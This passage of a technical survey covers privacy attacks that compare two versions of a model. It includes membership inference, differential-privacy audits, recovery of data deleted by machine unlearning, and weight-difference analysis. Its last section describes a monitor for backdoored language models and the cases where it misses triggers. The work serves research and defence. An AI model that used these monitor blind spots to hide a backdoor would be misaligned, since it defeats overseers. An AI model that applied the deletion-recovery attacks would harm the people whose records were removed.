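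A second version helps a lot with recent language models too. Jun and No (2026), in *JUMP*, attacked two fine-tuned diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in many hidden tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Their test hides the tokens in a text that are hardest for the model to predict, then compares how well the versions from before and after fine-tuning restore them. With the fine-tuned model alone, the average AUC was 0.61 for LLaDA and 0.64 for Dream. With the earlier version as well, it was 0.90 and 0.94. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary language models. It focuses on tokens that the fine-tuned model still gets wrong, because both versions tend to be confident about the rest.

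High scores on such tests deserve some suspicion. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *CheckMIABench* that the members and non-members in many benchmarks differ slightly in kind, for instance in date. On some of these benchmarks, "blind" methods that never use the model beat published attacks. Their remedy is to use a copy of the model saved midway through training on randomly ordered data. Data used before the save are members for that copy and data used afterward are non-members, and both come from the same source.

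### Why only two releases matter for a running mean

A developer may publish dozens of versions, and it isn't obvious how many of them help an attacker. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) answers this exactly for a simpler case, a running mean. Data arrive in batches of n records, and after each batch the publisher releases the mean of all records so far. The attacker wants to know whether a particular record was in batch τ.

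The subtraction that revealed the tenth salary also reveals the mean of a batch. If μ_τ is the mean released at step τ, the records add up to nτ · μ_τ after that step and n(τ − 1) · μ_(τ−1) before it. Dividing the difference by n gives the batch's mean:

batch mean at step τ = τ · μ_τ − (τ − 1) · μ_(τ−1).

If the running mean was 50 after nine batches and 51 after ten, the tenth batch had a mean of 10 × 51 − 9 × 50 = 60.

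Once the attacker has these two releases, the others add no information, which Michel and colleagues call the isolation property. Earlier releases cannot depend on a record that had not yet arrived. Each later release combines the previous mean with a fresh batch, which has the same distribution whether or not the record was in batch τ. So when the attacker compares the probability of the whole series with the record and without it, every factor cancels except the one for step τ.

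An invented example shows how much this helps. Each batch contains ten records, typical values average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the target record is 100. Including it raises the expected mean of its batch by 5, while chance typically moves that mean by about 3.2. Across ten batches, including it raises the expected mean by only 0.5, while chance typically moves the mean by 1. An attacker who sets a threshold halfway between the expected means with and without the record is wrong about one time in five with the two releases, and two times in five with the final release alone. As more batches arrive, the attacker can learn less about the record from the final release, but just as much from the two releases.

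An attacker who doesn't know when the record was added can compute the score at every step and take the highest. Each extra step adds another chance of a false positive, so this test weakens as the series grows. In simulations, it still beat the test on the final release alone. Sometimes the attacker does know the date, for example from when the person joined the service.

### From means to model weights

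A training step subtracts an average gradient from the weights, so comparing the weights before and after the step reveals that average. To test whether a record was used, an attacker takes the difference between the two sets of weights, removes the change that typical data would have caused, and checks whether the remainder points in the direction the record's gradient would have pushed the weights. The score emphasizes directions in which the gradients of ordinary records vary little, because a match there is less likely to be chance. Records with unusual gradients are the easiest to detect.

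Isolation holds only if the record was in a single update, the attacker has the version from just before that update, and the update depends only on that version and the new data. It fails if the optimiser carries over information from past gradients, as Adam does, and, strictly speaking, if a release combines many steps, as nearly all real releases do. In a Fashion-MNIST experiment, Michel and colleagues released the weights after every step and got an AUC of about 1.0. Comparing the record's loss in the first and last versions gave about 0.80. No company publishes its model after every step, so an attacker should expect an AUC below 1.0.

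### A limit on every such test

Differential privacy limits the success of any membership test, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it. M(D) stands for everything the developer releases after training on D, whether one version or a series. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible releases,

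Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number δ is a small allowance for failure, such as one in 100,000. Apart from that, one person's record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely. That factor is 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. If the attacker starts with even odds, the probability that a "member" verdict is right is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73 per cent at ε = 1 and 99.97 per cent at ε = 8. At ε = 8, then, the guarantee alone rules out very little, and any further protection must come from the practical difficulty of the attack.

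The standard way to train a model like this is DP-SGD. At each step, the training program computes a separate gradient for every record, shortens any that exceed a fixed length (clipping), and adds random noise to their sum. Clipping limits how much any one record can change the weights in that step, and the noise hides changes of about that size.

The definition also explains why an attacker and a privacy auditor use the same test. Suppose a test has a false-positive rate α and a false-negative rate β. It flags members with probability 1 − β and non-members with probability α, and the definition allows the first to exceed the second only by the factor e^ε, plus δ. Rearranging gives

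ε ≥ ln[(1 − δ − β) / α].

If a test correctly flags half the members and wrongly flags 10 per cent of non-members, the true ε is at least ln 5, or about 1.6, even if the developer has promised a lower value. To compute this bound, an auditor plants a canary in about half of many training runs and counts the test's errors, whereas an attacker runs the test only once, on a stranger's record. The auditor also chooses the canary and when to insert it, so the test can be as strong as possible.

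Michel and colleagues ran such an audit on Fashion-MNIST, using a simple classifier trained in five phases, with a version released after each. Each audit used 1,900 training runs. For the canary, they chose the picture with the most unusual gradient among 1,000 candidates and added it in the fifth phase. They trained the classifier with DP-SGD, which guaranteed ε = 8.

| Test | AUC | Lower bound on ε |
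|---|---|---|
| Weights before and after the canary's phase | 0.623 | 0.49 |
| Weights, phase unknown | 0.608 | 0.41 |
| Difference in loss across the phase | 0.534 | 0.10 |
| Ratio of losses across the phase | 0.533 | 0.07 |
| Final version only | 0.509 | 0.00 |

The final version was also the one released just after the canary was added, so no later training affected the last test. Its main disadvantage was not having the earlier version. Because it used the model's outputs, it is most fairly compared with the two loss tests. Adding the earlier version raised the bound from zero to 0.10, and access to the weights raised it much further. Even the highest bound, 0.49, is far below the guarantee of 8. The real leakage may be well under the guarantee, or a better test may exist, and an audit can't determine which. An audit can show that a model leaks at least a certain amount, but a bound of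 zero doesn't show that the model is safe.

Jagielski and colleagues came closer to the guarantee. For updates of 100 pictures trained on the new data alone, with ε between 0.12 and 1.09, several of their lower bounds were within a factor of 2.0 to 3.6 of the guarantee. Earlier audits of single models had left gaps of five to ten times. Update size may explain much of the difference from the 2026 audit, because one record matters more in an update of 100 pictures than in phases that use about 4,096 pictures at each step.

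### Groups of records and repeated releases

The guarantee weakens when one person contributes several records. Changing one record can multiply a probability by e^ε, so changing k records can multiply it by e^(kε). A procedure with guarantee ε for one record therefore has guarantee kε for a group of k (δ grows as well). For someone whose phone number appears in 50 emails, the guarantee is 50ε.

Guarantees for repeated releases add up in a similar way. Suppose a developer trains two versions on data that include the same record, with guarantees ε₁ and ε₂ and fresh noise each time. The record can change the probability of the first version by up to a factor of e^ε₁ and, whatever the first version was, that of the second by up to e^ε₂, so the probability of the pair can change by up to e^(ε₁+ε₂). Twelve monthly retrainings at ε = 1 therefore add up to 12 for anyone whose record stays in the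 data all year. More careful accounting can lower this total, but it still rises with every release. If each record is used in only one update, the total stays at ε, because later updates build on the released weights and don't use the record again. The five-phase audit kept its overall guarantee at 8 this way. These totals hold even if an attacker has kept every version.

A developer might want to hide the whole content of an update, not just each person's part in it. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that this would defeat the purpose of updating, because the privacy guarantee would have to cover every record in the update as a group, and with a guarantee that strong the new version could hardly be more useful than the old one. Differential privacy can hide whether one employee's email was in the training data, but an update that teaches a model about the company's business will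 still reveal what that business is.

### Defences tried on early language models

In 2020 Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested three defences against the search for phrases whose probability had risen. The first was DP-SGD, which they tested on a small network trained from scratch on about 900,000 tokens of news text, with 50 copies of a canary added. Without DP-SGD, the network predicted about 23 per cent of next tokens correctly. With it, accuracy was 11.89 per cent at ε = 5 and only 13.34 per cent at ε = 111, a setting too loose to give a meaningful formal guarantee.

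Private training removed the leak. The canary's differential score fell from 3.94 to 0.00045 at ε = 5 and to 0.0021 at ε = 111. Its first two words, which had ranked first among all two-word phrases, fell to about 9.5 millionth and 850,000th place, respectively. But the private networks predicted little more than the most common word of each type, such as "is" where a verb belonged, so they had hardly learned anything that could leak. The ε = 5 guarantee also applied only to single sentences, and for 50 copies of the canary it weakens to ε = 250.

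The second defence was to train the model further on public data before release, so that outsiders never get the version that came straight after the private data. This is the extra training that sharply lowered the mixed canary's score. When that canary was ten times rarer, its score fell from 0.46 to 0.01. The isolation property suggests that withholding a version helps because the attacker loses one of the two releases that matter most. However, this defence has no formal guarantee, and it depends on the developer keeping the intermediate version private.

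The third defence was to return only the k most likely tokens from the updated model. The attacker still had full access to the old version. As k shrank, the phrases the attacker recovered looked less like the private messages and more like ordinary text. A phone keyboard that shows three suggestions would work just as well with this limit. At the same k, continued training still leaked more than retraining. The defence doesn't work once the developer has published the weights, and for models on people's phones it needs protected hardware to hide the full output.

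How a developer carries out an update can also affect how much it leaks. In experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, training on old and new data together generally leaked less when the update was small, and training on the new data alone leaked less when it was large. The crossover point varied between datasets, so a developer would have to run the attack to find it.

### What private fine-tuning costs now

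Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four models of one to two billion weights with LoRA. The data combined news classification, the extraction of personal details, and MNLI, a reasoning task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They added email addresses and phone numbers as canaries, each appearing between 1 and 50 times. After ordinary fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B, when given the preceding text, completed 94 per cent of the canaries that had appeared ten times. With DP-SGD at ε = 3, 5 or 8, none of the four models completed any canaries, and a membership test did no better than chance.

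The percentages below are accuracies without privacy and at ε = 5.

| Model | News, ordinary | News, private | MNLI, ordinary | MNLI, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 92.6 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 79.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 91.6 | 86.0 | 80.6 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.1 | 76.0 | 79.5 | 47.2 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 90.7 | 83.3 | 59.9 | 36.7 |

The loss in accuracy depends heavily on the model. Gemma-2-2B lost 5 points on news and 8 on MNLI, while Llama lost 32 on MNLI, where guessing gives about 33 per cent. In a second set of runs, with all other training settings held equal, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MNLI fell further, from 86.5 to 73.8 per cent. As in 2020, weakening the privacy guarantee helped very little. Moving from ε = 3 to ε = 8 raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy by less than one point on either task.

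The 2020 network lost about half its accuracy, and Gemma-2-2B lost less than a tenth in the first set of runs. These figures aren't directly comparable, because choosing among three or four labels is much easier than picking the next word from 10,000. A real improvement is still likely, because the old network had to learn English despite the noise added for privacy, whereas a modern model has learned English before private training starts. That earlier learning has no privacy guarantee unless the developer trained the base model privately too.

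Noor and colleagues also tried clipping without noise, which barely reduces accuracy but is not a dependable defence. For Gemma-2-2B, it cut the recovery of canaries that appeared ten times from 88 to 41 per cent. At 50 copies it made no difference, and for Gemma-3-1B it raised recovery from 62 to 83 per cent.

Private fine-tuning works worst when an update is meant to teach new facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data ended. They then had it write articles on the same subjects and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On AI products, 32.9 per cent of the original model's claims were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7 per cent. Private fine-tuning gave 33.8 per cent at ε = 16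 and 31.6 per cent at the stricter ε = 8, which is below the original model's score. This is close to what we would expect from the 2020 argument about hiding a whole update, because private training treats a fact that appears in only a few documents much like a private detail.

Training privately from the start reduces a model's capability even more. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with one billion parameters, the largest open-weight model trained this way at the time. Tests found no memorised training text, but the model is less capable than ordinary ones, performing about as well on standard benchmarks as GPT-2 XL from 2019.

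*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ε = 8 protects against someone who has the base model, using Pythia-1B, a small open model. Without this protection, an attack that compares the fine-tuned model's loss with the base model's had an average AUC of 0.88 on data unlike the base model's training data and 0.97 on similar data. At ε = 8, these fell to 0.51 and 0.55, close to guessing. A stronger attack, which compares the target with a second model fine-tuned on other data from the same source, still reached 0.73 and 0.78.

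Those last two figures may overstate the leak. For small δ, the definition caps the expected AUC at e^ε / (1 + e^ε), about 0.52 at ε = 0.1, but the stronger attack averaged 0.61 and 0.64 at that setting. Something other than leakage from the target model must have contributed. It may have been a difference between the member and non-member sets of the kind Wang and colleagues describe, or the practice of reporting the best result from a range of attack settings.

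## Does deleting data from a model expose the deleted data?

Deleting a record can reveal what was in it. Suppose the tenth person in the salary example leaves and asks the publisher to remove their figure. The average falls back to 50,000, and the same subtraction as before reveals their salary. Deleting data from a model creates the same problem. The training data for the two versions may differ only in the records someone wanted to hide, whereas an ordinary update may mix together thousands of new records.

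Privacy laws in Europe and California give people the right to demand that their data be deleted. Machine unlearning is the removal of that data's influence from a trained model. In exact unlearning, the developer retrains the model without the data. Retraining a large model is expensive, so approximate methods instead adjust the existing weights until the model behaves roughly as a retrained one would.

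Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) were the first to study the resulting leak, in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*. They retrained simple classifiers without one record, then tested whether an attacker who could query both versions could identify that record as deleted. The attacker trained a detector on shadow models, much as Salem and colleagues had done for added data. For a decision tree that generalised well, a standard membership test on the original version had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing, while the test using both versions reached 0.89. A classifier that generalises well is about as confident on new records as on its training records, so one version reveals little about whether a record was used in training, but an attacker with both versions can check whether confidence on the record changed after its deletion.

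Deleting records in batches gives some protection, because each record's effect mixes with the others'. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the attack's AUC fell from 0.97 for a single deletion to 0.84 when the developer removed 0.2 per cent of the records at once. Returning only the predicted class, without probabilities, brought the attack's performance close to random guessing.

### Recovering deleted text after retraining

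An attacker in Chen and colleagues' experiments already has the record and only wants to confirm that it was in the data. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the deleted text itself after exact unlearning, in *Breaking the Gold Standard* (also known as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*). Their attacker has either the weights or the logits of both versions, including logits saved from the old version before the deletion. The attacker also knows the first half of each deleted record and wants the second half. For a medical record, the known part might be a patient's name and date of birth.

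Let p_old and p_new be the probabilities that the versions before and after the deletion give to a possible next token, and let q be its probability in the deleted data. Wu and colleagues imagine turning the new version back into the old one by training it on the deleted data. They assume that this would move its predictions part of the way towards q:

p_old ∝ p_new^(1−λ) · q^λ,

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the amount of training. Taking logarithms and solving for q gives the guidance formula, up to a constant:

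log q = log p_new + w · (log p_old − log p_new), with w = 1/λ.

The attacker starts from the new version's prediction, moves towards the old version's, and continues past it. This is the same calculation as in Contrastive Decoding Diffing, with w equal to 1 + β, except that here the older version saw the data.

Suppose a deleted letter said that a patient had lupus. After the patient's name and "was diagnosed with", the old version gives "asthma" a probability of 0.30 and "lupus" 0.20. In the new version, "asthma" stays at 0.30 and "lupus" falls to 0.02. An attacker with only the old version would guess asthma. With w = 2, the formula gives 0.3² / 0.3 = 0.3 for "asthma" and 0.2² / 0.02 = 2 for "lupus", so an attacker with both versions would guess lupus. The attacker again filters out unlikely tokens, in this case any that are less than 1/100,000 as likely as the old version's first choice.

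Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two public models, Phi-1.5 and the larger Llama2-7B, on three datasets: BBC news (from a benchmark called MUSE), questions and answers about invented authors (TOFU), and biology papers (WMDP). They then fine-tuned the original public models again without a random tenth of the data. They counted a deleted record as an exact match if the attacker's text contained every missing word in the right order. The table gives the percentage of deleted records that were exact matches.

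| Deleted data | Model | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| MUSE | Llama2-7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU | Llama2-7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| WMDP | Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| WMDP | Llama2-7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Retraining protected the deleted data well from anyone who had only the new version. Someone who had kept the old Phi-1.5 could already recover 10.1 per cent of the news records, and the deletion more than doubled that share. For Llama2-7B on the same data, most of the leak came from the old version, and the deletion added only 5.4 percentage points.

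Comparing the two versions helps less when the old version has already memorised the data. In the formula, thorough training brings λ close to 1, so w is also close to 1 and the result is close to the old version's own prediction. The old version also completes more of the records by itself, which leaves fewer for the comparison to recover. When Wu and colleagues trained the old version for more passes through the data, the advantage of having both versions gradually declined, and the best value of w fell as the formula predicts. The comparison helps most with records that the old version learned only partly. A developer therefore can't assume that a record was safe to delete just because the old version never recited it.

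Wu and colleagues also had a language model write 1,000 realistic medical records, then deleted 100 of them from a model trained on them. Given details such as the patient's name, date of birth and visit date, the attack recovered 21 of the deleted records, compared with 14 using the old version alone and none using the new one alone. The models were trained on these records for 11 passes, rather than the two or three used in the other tests, so a model trained for fewer passes might leak less.

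Two defences had little success. Adding unrelated text to the retraining data, up to ten times the amount deleted, reduced recovery only slightly. This fits the earlier finding that harmless data does little to hide private phrases when a developer retrains. Adding enough noise during retraining removed most of the advantage of having both versions, but also nearly everything the model had learned from the remaining data.

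### Approximate unlearning can leak more

Gradient ascent, a common approximate method for deleting data, runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, changing the weights so that the model is less likely to produce it. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack on models altered this way. The attacker needs the weights from before and after the deletion but doesn't need to know any of the deleted text.

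The attack first looks for changed rows in the embedding table, which often amount to a list of the tokens in the deleted text. It then builds sentences from those tokens with a form of beam search. If P_old and P_new are a candidate's perplexities under the two versions, its score is

(P_new − P_old) / P_old^A,

where the exponent A grows with the length of the candidate. The numerator is large for text that the deletion made much harder to predict. The denominator penalises text that the old version also found implausible, and it counts for more as a sentence takes shape, because even a genuine sentence can look unlikely after two or three words.

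When the researchers deleted eight news sentences at a time from Llama2-7B by gradient ascent, the attack recovered 94 per cent of them. An attack that used the list of changed tokens but ranked candidates only by the old version's perplexity recovered 38 per cent. With 128 deleted sentences, the full attack still recovered 74 per cent. An attacker who sees only output probabilities has to search the whole vocabulary, which lowered recovery from 76 to 55 per cent in a test on a smaller model.

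The attack in *TRACE* was much less effective after exact retraining, though it still recovered a small fraction of the deleted samples. Wu and colleagues found the opposite pattern with their own method. On the invented authors, recovery from Phi-1.5 rose from 7.0 to 12.0 per cent after exact retraining, but only to 7.3 per cent after gradient ascent, probably because gradient ascent had badly damaged the model's general performance. The guidance formula uses every change in the predictions as evidence about the deleted text, so widespread damage makes it less reliable. The attack in *TRACE* avoids much of this problem because it uses only the changed tokens and looks for whole sentences that became harder to predict. A deletion method that resists one attack may therefore do badly against another, and a developer who tests against only one attack could choose the wrong method.

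### People who asked for nothing

A deletion can also expose people whose records stay in the data. When Chen and colleagues deleted one record, they found only a slight effect, and the AUC for recognising the remaining records stayed below 0.6. Later studies deleted more data and found larger effects.

In the *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is the person who requests the deletion. They have a good reason to query both versions, because they need to check that the deletion happened. To infer whether any other image was in the training data, the attacker compares the model's confidence in the correct label before and after the deletion. Confidence stays high on retained images because the model has memorised them. It shifts more on images the model wasn't trained on, because the model has lost some of the examples it was generalising from.

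Xue and colleagues compared versions of a classifier of small colour photographs from before and after the deletion of 5 per cent of its training images. They could tell retained images from unseen ones 94 per cent of the time, against 84 to 86 per cent with either version alone. But the classifier's accuracy on new images had dropped from 81 to 67 per cent after retraining, an unusually large loss for 5 per cent of the data, which may have made the attack easier. A classifier of house numbers is a fairer example because its accuracy fell by only half a point. Comparing its two versions gave the right answer 82 per cent of the time, against 69 to 70 per cent with one version. The classifiers got every retained image right, so they had memorised their training data more than many deployed models would. Few individuals could request the deletion of 5 per cent of a dataset, but a group could,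 and an attacker might also exploit other people's requests.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, TC-UMIA, that sorts records into deleted, retained and unseen. It uses the probability the model assigns to each record's correct label before and after deletion. The difference between the two probabilities helps identify deleted records, because the model becomes less confident about them. The sum helps separate retained records, which tend to score high both times, from unseen ones, which score lower both times.

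On a collection of photographs called TinyImageNet, a standard membership test identified 72 per cent of retained images before the deletion and 83 or 86 per cent afterwards (the paper gives both figures). TC-UMIA identified 95 per cent. A model retrained on fewer records probably fits each of them more closely, which would explain why the new version alone exposes retained images more than the old one does. Comparing the versions helps, but less than these percentages suggest, because they count only retained images and a test that labelled every image as retained would score 100. On F1, a measure that also penalises false alarms, TC-UMIA scored 93 for retained images, compared with 89 for running the standard test on each version separately and combining the answers.

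Fu and colleagues also tested TC-UMIA on a language model with 70 million weights, fine-tuned to classify short texts. After they retrained the model without 2 per cent of the sentences, TC-UMIA sorted 74 per cent of records correctly into the three groups, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. For the retained records, though, it did no better than an adapted version of Chen and colleagues' attack. Neither study tested retained records in a large model that writes text, so the risk for those records is still uncertain.

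### A security definition for the remaining data

These experiments leave open whether perfect retraining is the right goal for a deletion. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, argue that perfect retraining is not enough to guarantee privacy. Suppose seven people earn 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 60 and 70 thousand, and a publisher releases the median, 45. Alice, who earns 60, asks the publisher to delete her data. With six salaries left, the publisher releases the lower of the two middle values, 40. Alice has now learned another person's exact salary, which she could not have found without having her data deleted.

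A similar attack works on a program that divides numbers into two clusters and publishes the mean of each. An attacker deletes one of their own numbers from the far right, which moves the boundary between the clusters to the left. If the left cluster goes from ten numbers with a mean of 20 to nine with a mean of 19, the number that crossed the boundary must be 10 × 20 − 9 × 19 = 29. The program doesn't publish the cluster sizes, but the attacker can usually work them out from the total count, because only whole numbers of records can move. In simulations, the attack recovered several numbers that belonged to other people.

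Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns a task designed to make deletions leak as much as possible. The dataset contains ordinary records and a few marker records that the attacker controls. The publisher must give approximate answers to one batch of counting questions about the ordinary records, and the number of markers determines which batch. Answering one batch reveals little, and the publisher can do it with differential privacy. But each time the attacker deletes enough markers, a publisher that follows perfect retraining must answer the next batch. Together, the answers let the attacker reconstruct almost every ordinary record. The number of deletions must grow with the dataset, but it can grow as slowly as one likes.

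No real service is likely to perform this task, but the theorem means that, in general, a developer can't show that the remaining data are safe just by showing that every deletion matched perfect retraining.

The definition that Cohen and colleagues propose asks whether someone could have predicted the updates without access to the remaining data. Let A(D) be the first release from dataset D, and let A(D, y₁, …, yᵢ) be the release after the deletion of records y₁ to yᵢ. The procedure is k-undeleted-safe if there is a program Sim, called a simulator, such that for every dataset and every sequence of up to k deletions,

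Sim(A(D), y₁, …, yₖ) ≈ (A(D), A(D, y₁), …, A(D, y₁, …, yₖ)).

The simulator receives only the first release and the deleted records. If it can produce a series of releases that looks like the real one, the real series can't reveal anything more about the people whose records remain. Stronger versions of the definition cover attackers who choose each deletion after seeing the results of the previous ones.

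An exact sum satisfies the definition, because anyone who knows the first total and the deleted values can calculate every later total. A public bulletin board from which people can remove their posts also satisfies it. Several earlier definitions that were strict enough to block the attacks on retained data ruled out both the sum and the bulletin board. The exact median of a set of salaries does not satisfy the definition, because a deletion can shift the median to a remaining person's salary, which no simulator could calculate from the first median and the deleted values.

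Some forms of machine learning also qualify. If a method needs only a small set of counts from the data, the developer can release those counts once with differential privacy and then subtract each deleted record's contribution. For a sum, the error then stays the same no matter how many records are deleted. Protecting the deleted records as well would require an error that grows with the number of deletions.

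The definition deliberately leaves out two risks. It doesn't limit what the first release reveals, so a publisher could release the entire dataset at the start and still satisfy it. It also doesn't protect the person who leaves, whose value anyone can still find by subtracting one sum from the next. Cohen and colleagues argue that people can weigh that risk before asking for deletion, while those who stay have no say. Ordinary retraining of a neural network probably doesn't meet the definition, since Xue and colleagues learned more about retained images from the second version than from the first.

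### Who keeps the old version?

Most of these attacks fail if the attacker has no access to the old version. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, consider it more realistic to assume that outsiders see only the final model. This is reasonable for some commercial services, where the company can withdraw the old version and return text without probabilities. An attacker who wants to use Wu and colleagues' method must then have saved the old version's logits for the right records before the records were deleted. Even these may not be enough, because they cover only the continuations the attacker tried at the time. If the guided text differs from those continuations, the attacker needs the old version again.

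Some people have both versions even when the public doesn't. Companies keep old versions to undo faulty updates or investigate complaints, which gives engineers and auditors access to both. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data, each participant may receive every version. If two versions differ by only one deletion, any participant can compare them and try to recover the data that another participant asked to remove.

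Withdrawing the old version also protects people less after approximate unlearning, because the new version alone may retain traces of the deleted data. Naderloui and colleagues chose especially vulnerable text sequences, deleted them from a small language model by gradient ascent, and tested whether the final model's response to them differed from its response to text it was never trained on. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, their test identified up to 54 per cent of the deleted sequences.

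The assumption that outsiders lack the old version fails for models with published weights, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Publishing a retrained version protects the deleted records from anyone who downloads only that version, but anyone who kept the old copy can then compare the two.

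## What do the changed weights say about what the model was taught?

An auditor with both copies of a model usually wants to know what new behaviour the training produced, not which records went into it. Testing a candidate text against the weight difference, ΔW, does little to help, because an auditor looking for a hidden behaviour has no text to test. Researchers instead start by looking for structure in ΔW, which doesn't require a candidate text.

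### Splitting the weight difference into directions

Singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into simple pieces, ordered from the largest to the smallest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction v in the layer's input and adds to the output along one direction u. Its singular value σ sets how strongly it responds. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions.

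Suppose an update changes the weights of a tiny layer with two inputs and two outputs, and the change, ΔW, has the rows (6, 8) and (0.8, −0.6). Multiply ΔW by the input (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The first output changes by 6 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.8 = 10 and the second by 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The input (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the first, changes the outputs by 0 and 1. The singular values are therefore 10 and 1. The piece of ΔW with singular value 10 has the rows (6, 8) and (0, 0), and it makes up 99 per cent of the change, measured by the sum of the squared entries. An analyst could ask what kind of text produces inputs near (0.6, 0.8) and ignore the rest of the change.

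Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, give a simplified argument for why the largest directions tend to carry what fine-tuning taught. If a layer multiplies its input v by W, the gradient on that example is gvᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. After T steps of gradient descent on the same input,

ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)vᵀ.

However many steps there are, the result is a single piece with input direction v. Real training uses many different inputs, and v shifts as the earlier layers change. But if the same trigger phrase appears in hundreds of examples, the layer receives a similar vector each time, so those steps mostly add up, while steps from unrelated examples point in many directions and add up less.

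There is some direct evidence that the directions are meaningful. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) examines CLIP, a model that matches images with text, before and after fine-tuning on specialised image collections. The researchers matched the singular directions of ΔW with descriptive phrases, and a language model judged that most of the phrases fitted the subject of the fine-tuning. For example, when CLIP was fine-tuned on photographs of flowers, the top directions matched phrases such as "alpine flowers".

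The top directions don't always contain most of the change, though. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares two versions of a code-writing model with 32 billion weights. The ten largest directions in each layer accounted for only 10 to 19 per cent of the squared change. In a LoRA adapter of rank 8, by contrast, the top eight directions contain all of the change, because BA can have at most eight. For a fully fine-tuned model, the top directions are a sensible place to start, but an analyst who stops there may miss something.

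### Watching the directions while the model runs

Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions to monitor a deployed model. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running vector for each token. For each part, the researchers compute ΔW for the matrix that produces its output and keep the 20 largest output directions. That makes 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 in a model with 32 layers, although the monitor skips the last three layers for numerical reasons.

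The monitor then sets a normal range for each direction by running the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and recording the lowest and highest cosine similarity that any token's activation reaches. If any token in a new conversation falls outside one of these ranges by more than 0.01, the monitor flags the conversation and widens that range to include the token's value. For example, if the normal range for one direction is −0.08 to 0.11, the monitor flags a conversation with one token at 0.34, even if all the others are near zero.

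The researchers tested this on backdoored models that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. The nine set-ups covered LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from poisoned human feedback. In eight of them, the monitor flagged 93 to 100 per cent of triggered prompts, with a false positive rate below 1 per cent.

In the ninth, it flagged only 27 per cent of triggered prompts, or 67 per cent when it also processed the model's answer. Any of three words could trigger that backdoor, and two of them, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in the conversations used to set the normal ranges. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low rates to this overlap. But when they trained a similar model with three rare trigger words, the rates rose only to 53 and 70 per cent, so common words can't be the whole explanation. The training data also matters. In an earlier version of the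 study, the fully fine-tuned models were trained on poorer data and often wrote incoherently, and the monitor flagged on average between 38 and 82 per cent of triggered prompts, depending on the type of trigger.

The same monitor can recognise topics that a developer has tried to remove from a model. Counting both prompts and answers, it flagged 91 per cent of questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95 per cent of harmful requests in a model trained to break off harmful answers. For a model trained to forget hazardous biology and computer security, the rate was only 36 per cent. The monitor wrongly flagged less than 2 per cent of ordinary conversations. Approximate unlearning therefore leaves a mark in the weights that can show which subjects the developer tried to remove.

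The method was reliable only when the researchers subtracted the base model's weights. On five models trained with poisoned human feedback, the method using ΔW flagged at least 98.7 per cent of triggered prompts. When the researchers decomposed the fine-tuned weights alone, it still flagged every triggered prompt for two of the models. For the other three, it flagged only 41, 7 and 6 per cent, along with about 10 per cent of ordinary conversations.

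A monitor like this raises an alarm when someone uses the trigger, but an auditor can't use it to find the trigger in advance. It will also miss the trigger if the trigger already occurred while the monitor was learning the normal ranges.

### How much ordinary text the monitor needs

Each of the 1,280 monitored directions can raise a false alarm, and Zhong and Raghunathan derive an upper limit on how often this happens. Suppose n − 1 ordinary conversations have set the range of similarities for one direction, and another ordinary conversation arrives. If all n come from the same source, each is equally likely to have the highest similarity, so the new one exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/n. It falls below the old minimum with the same probability. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 2/n for one direction and at most about 2t/n for t directions.

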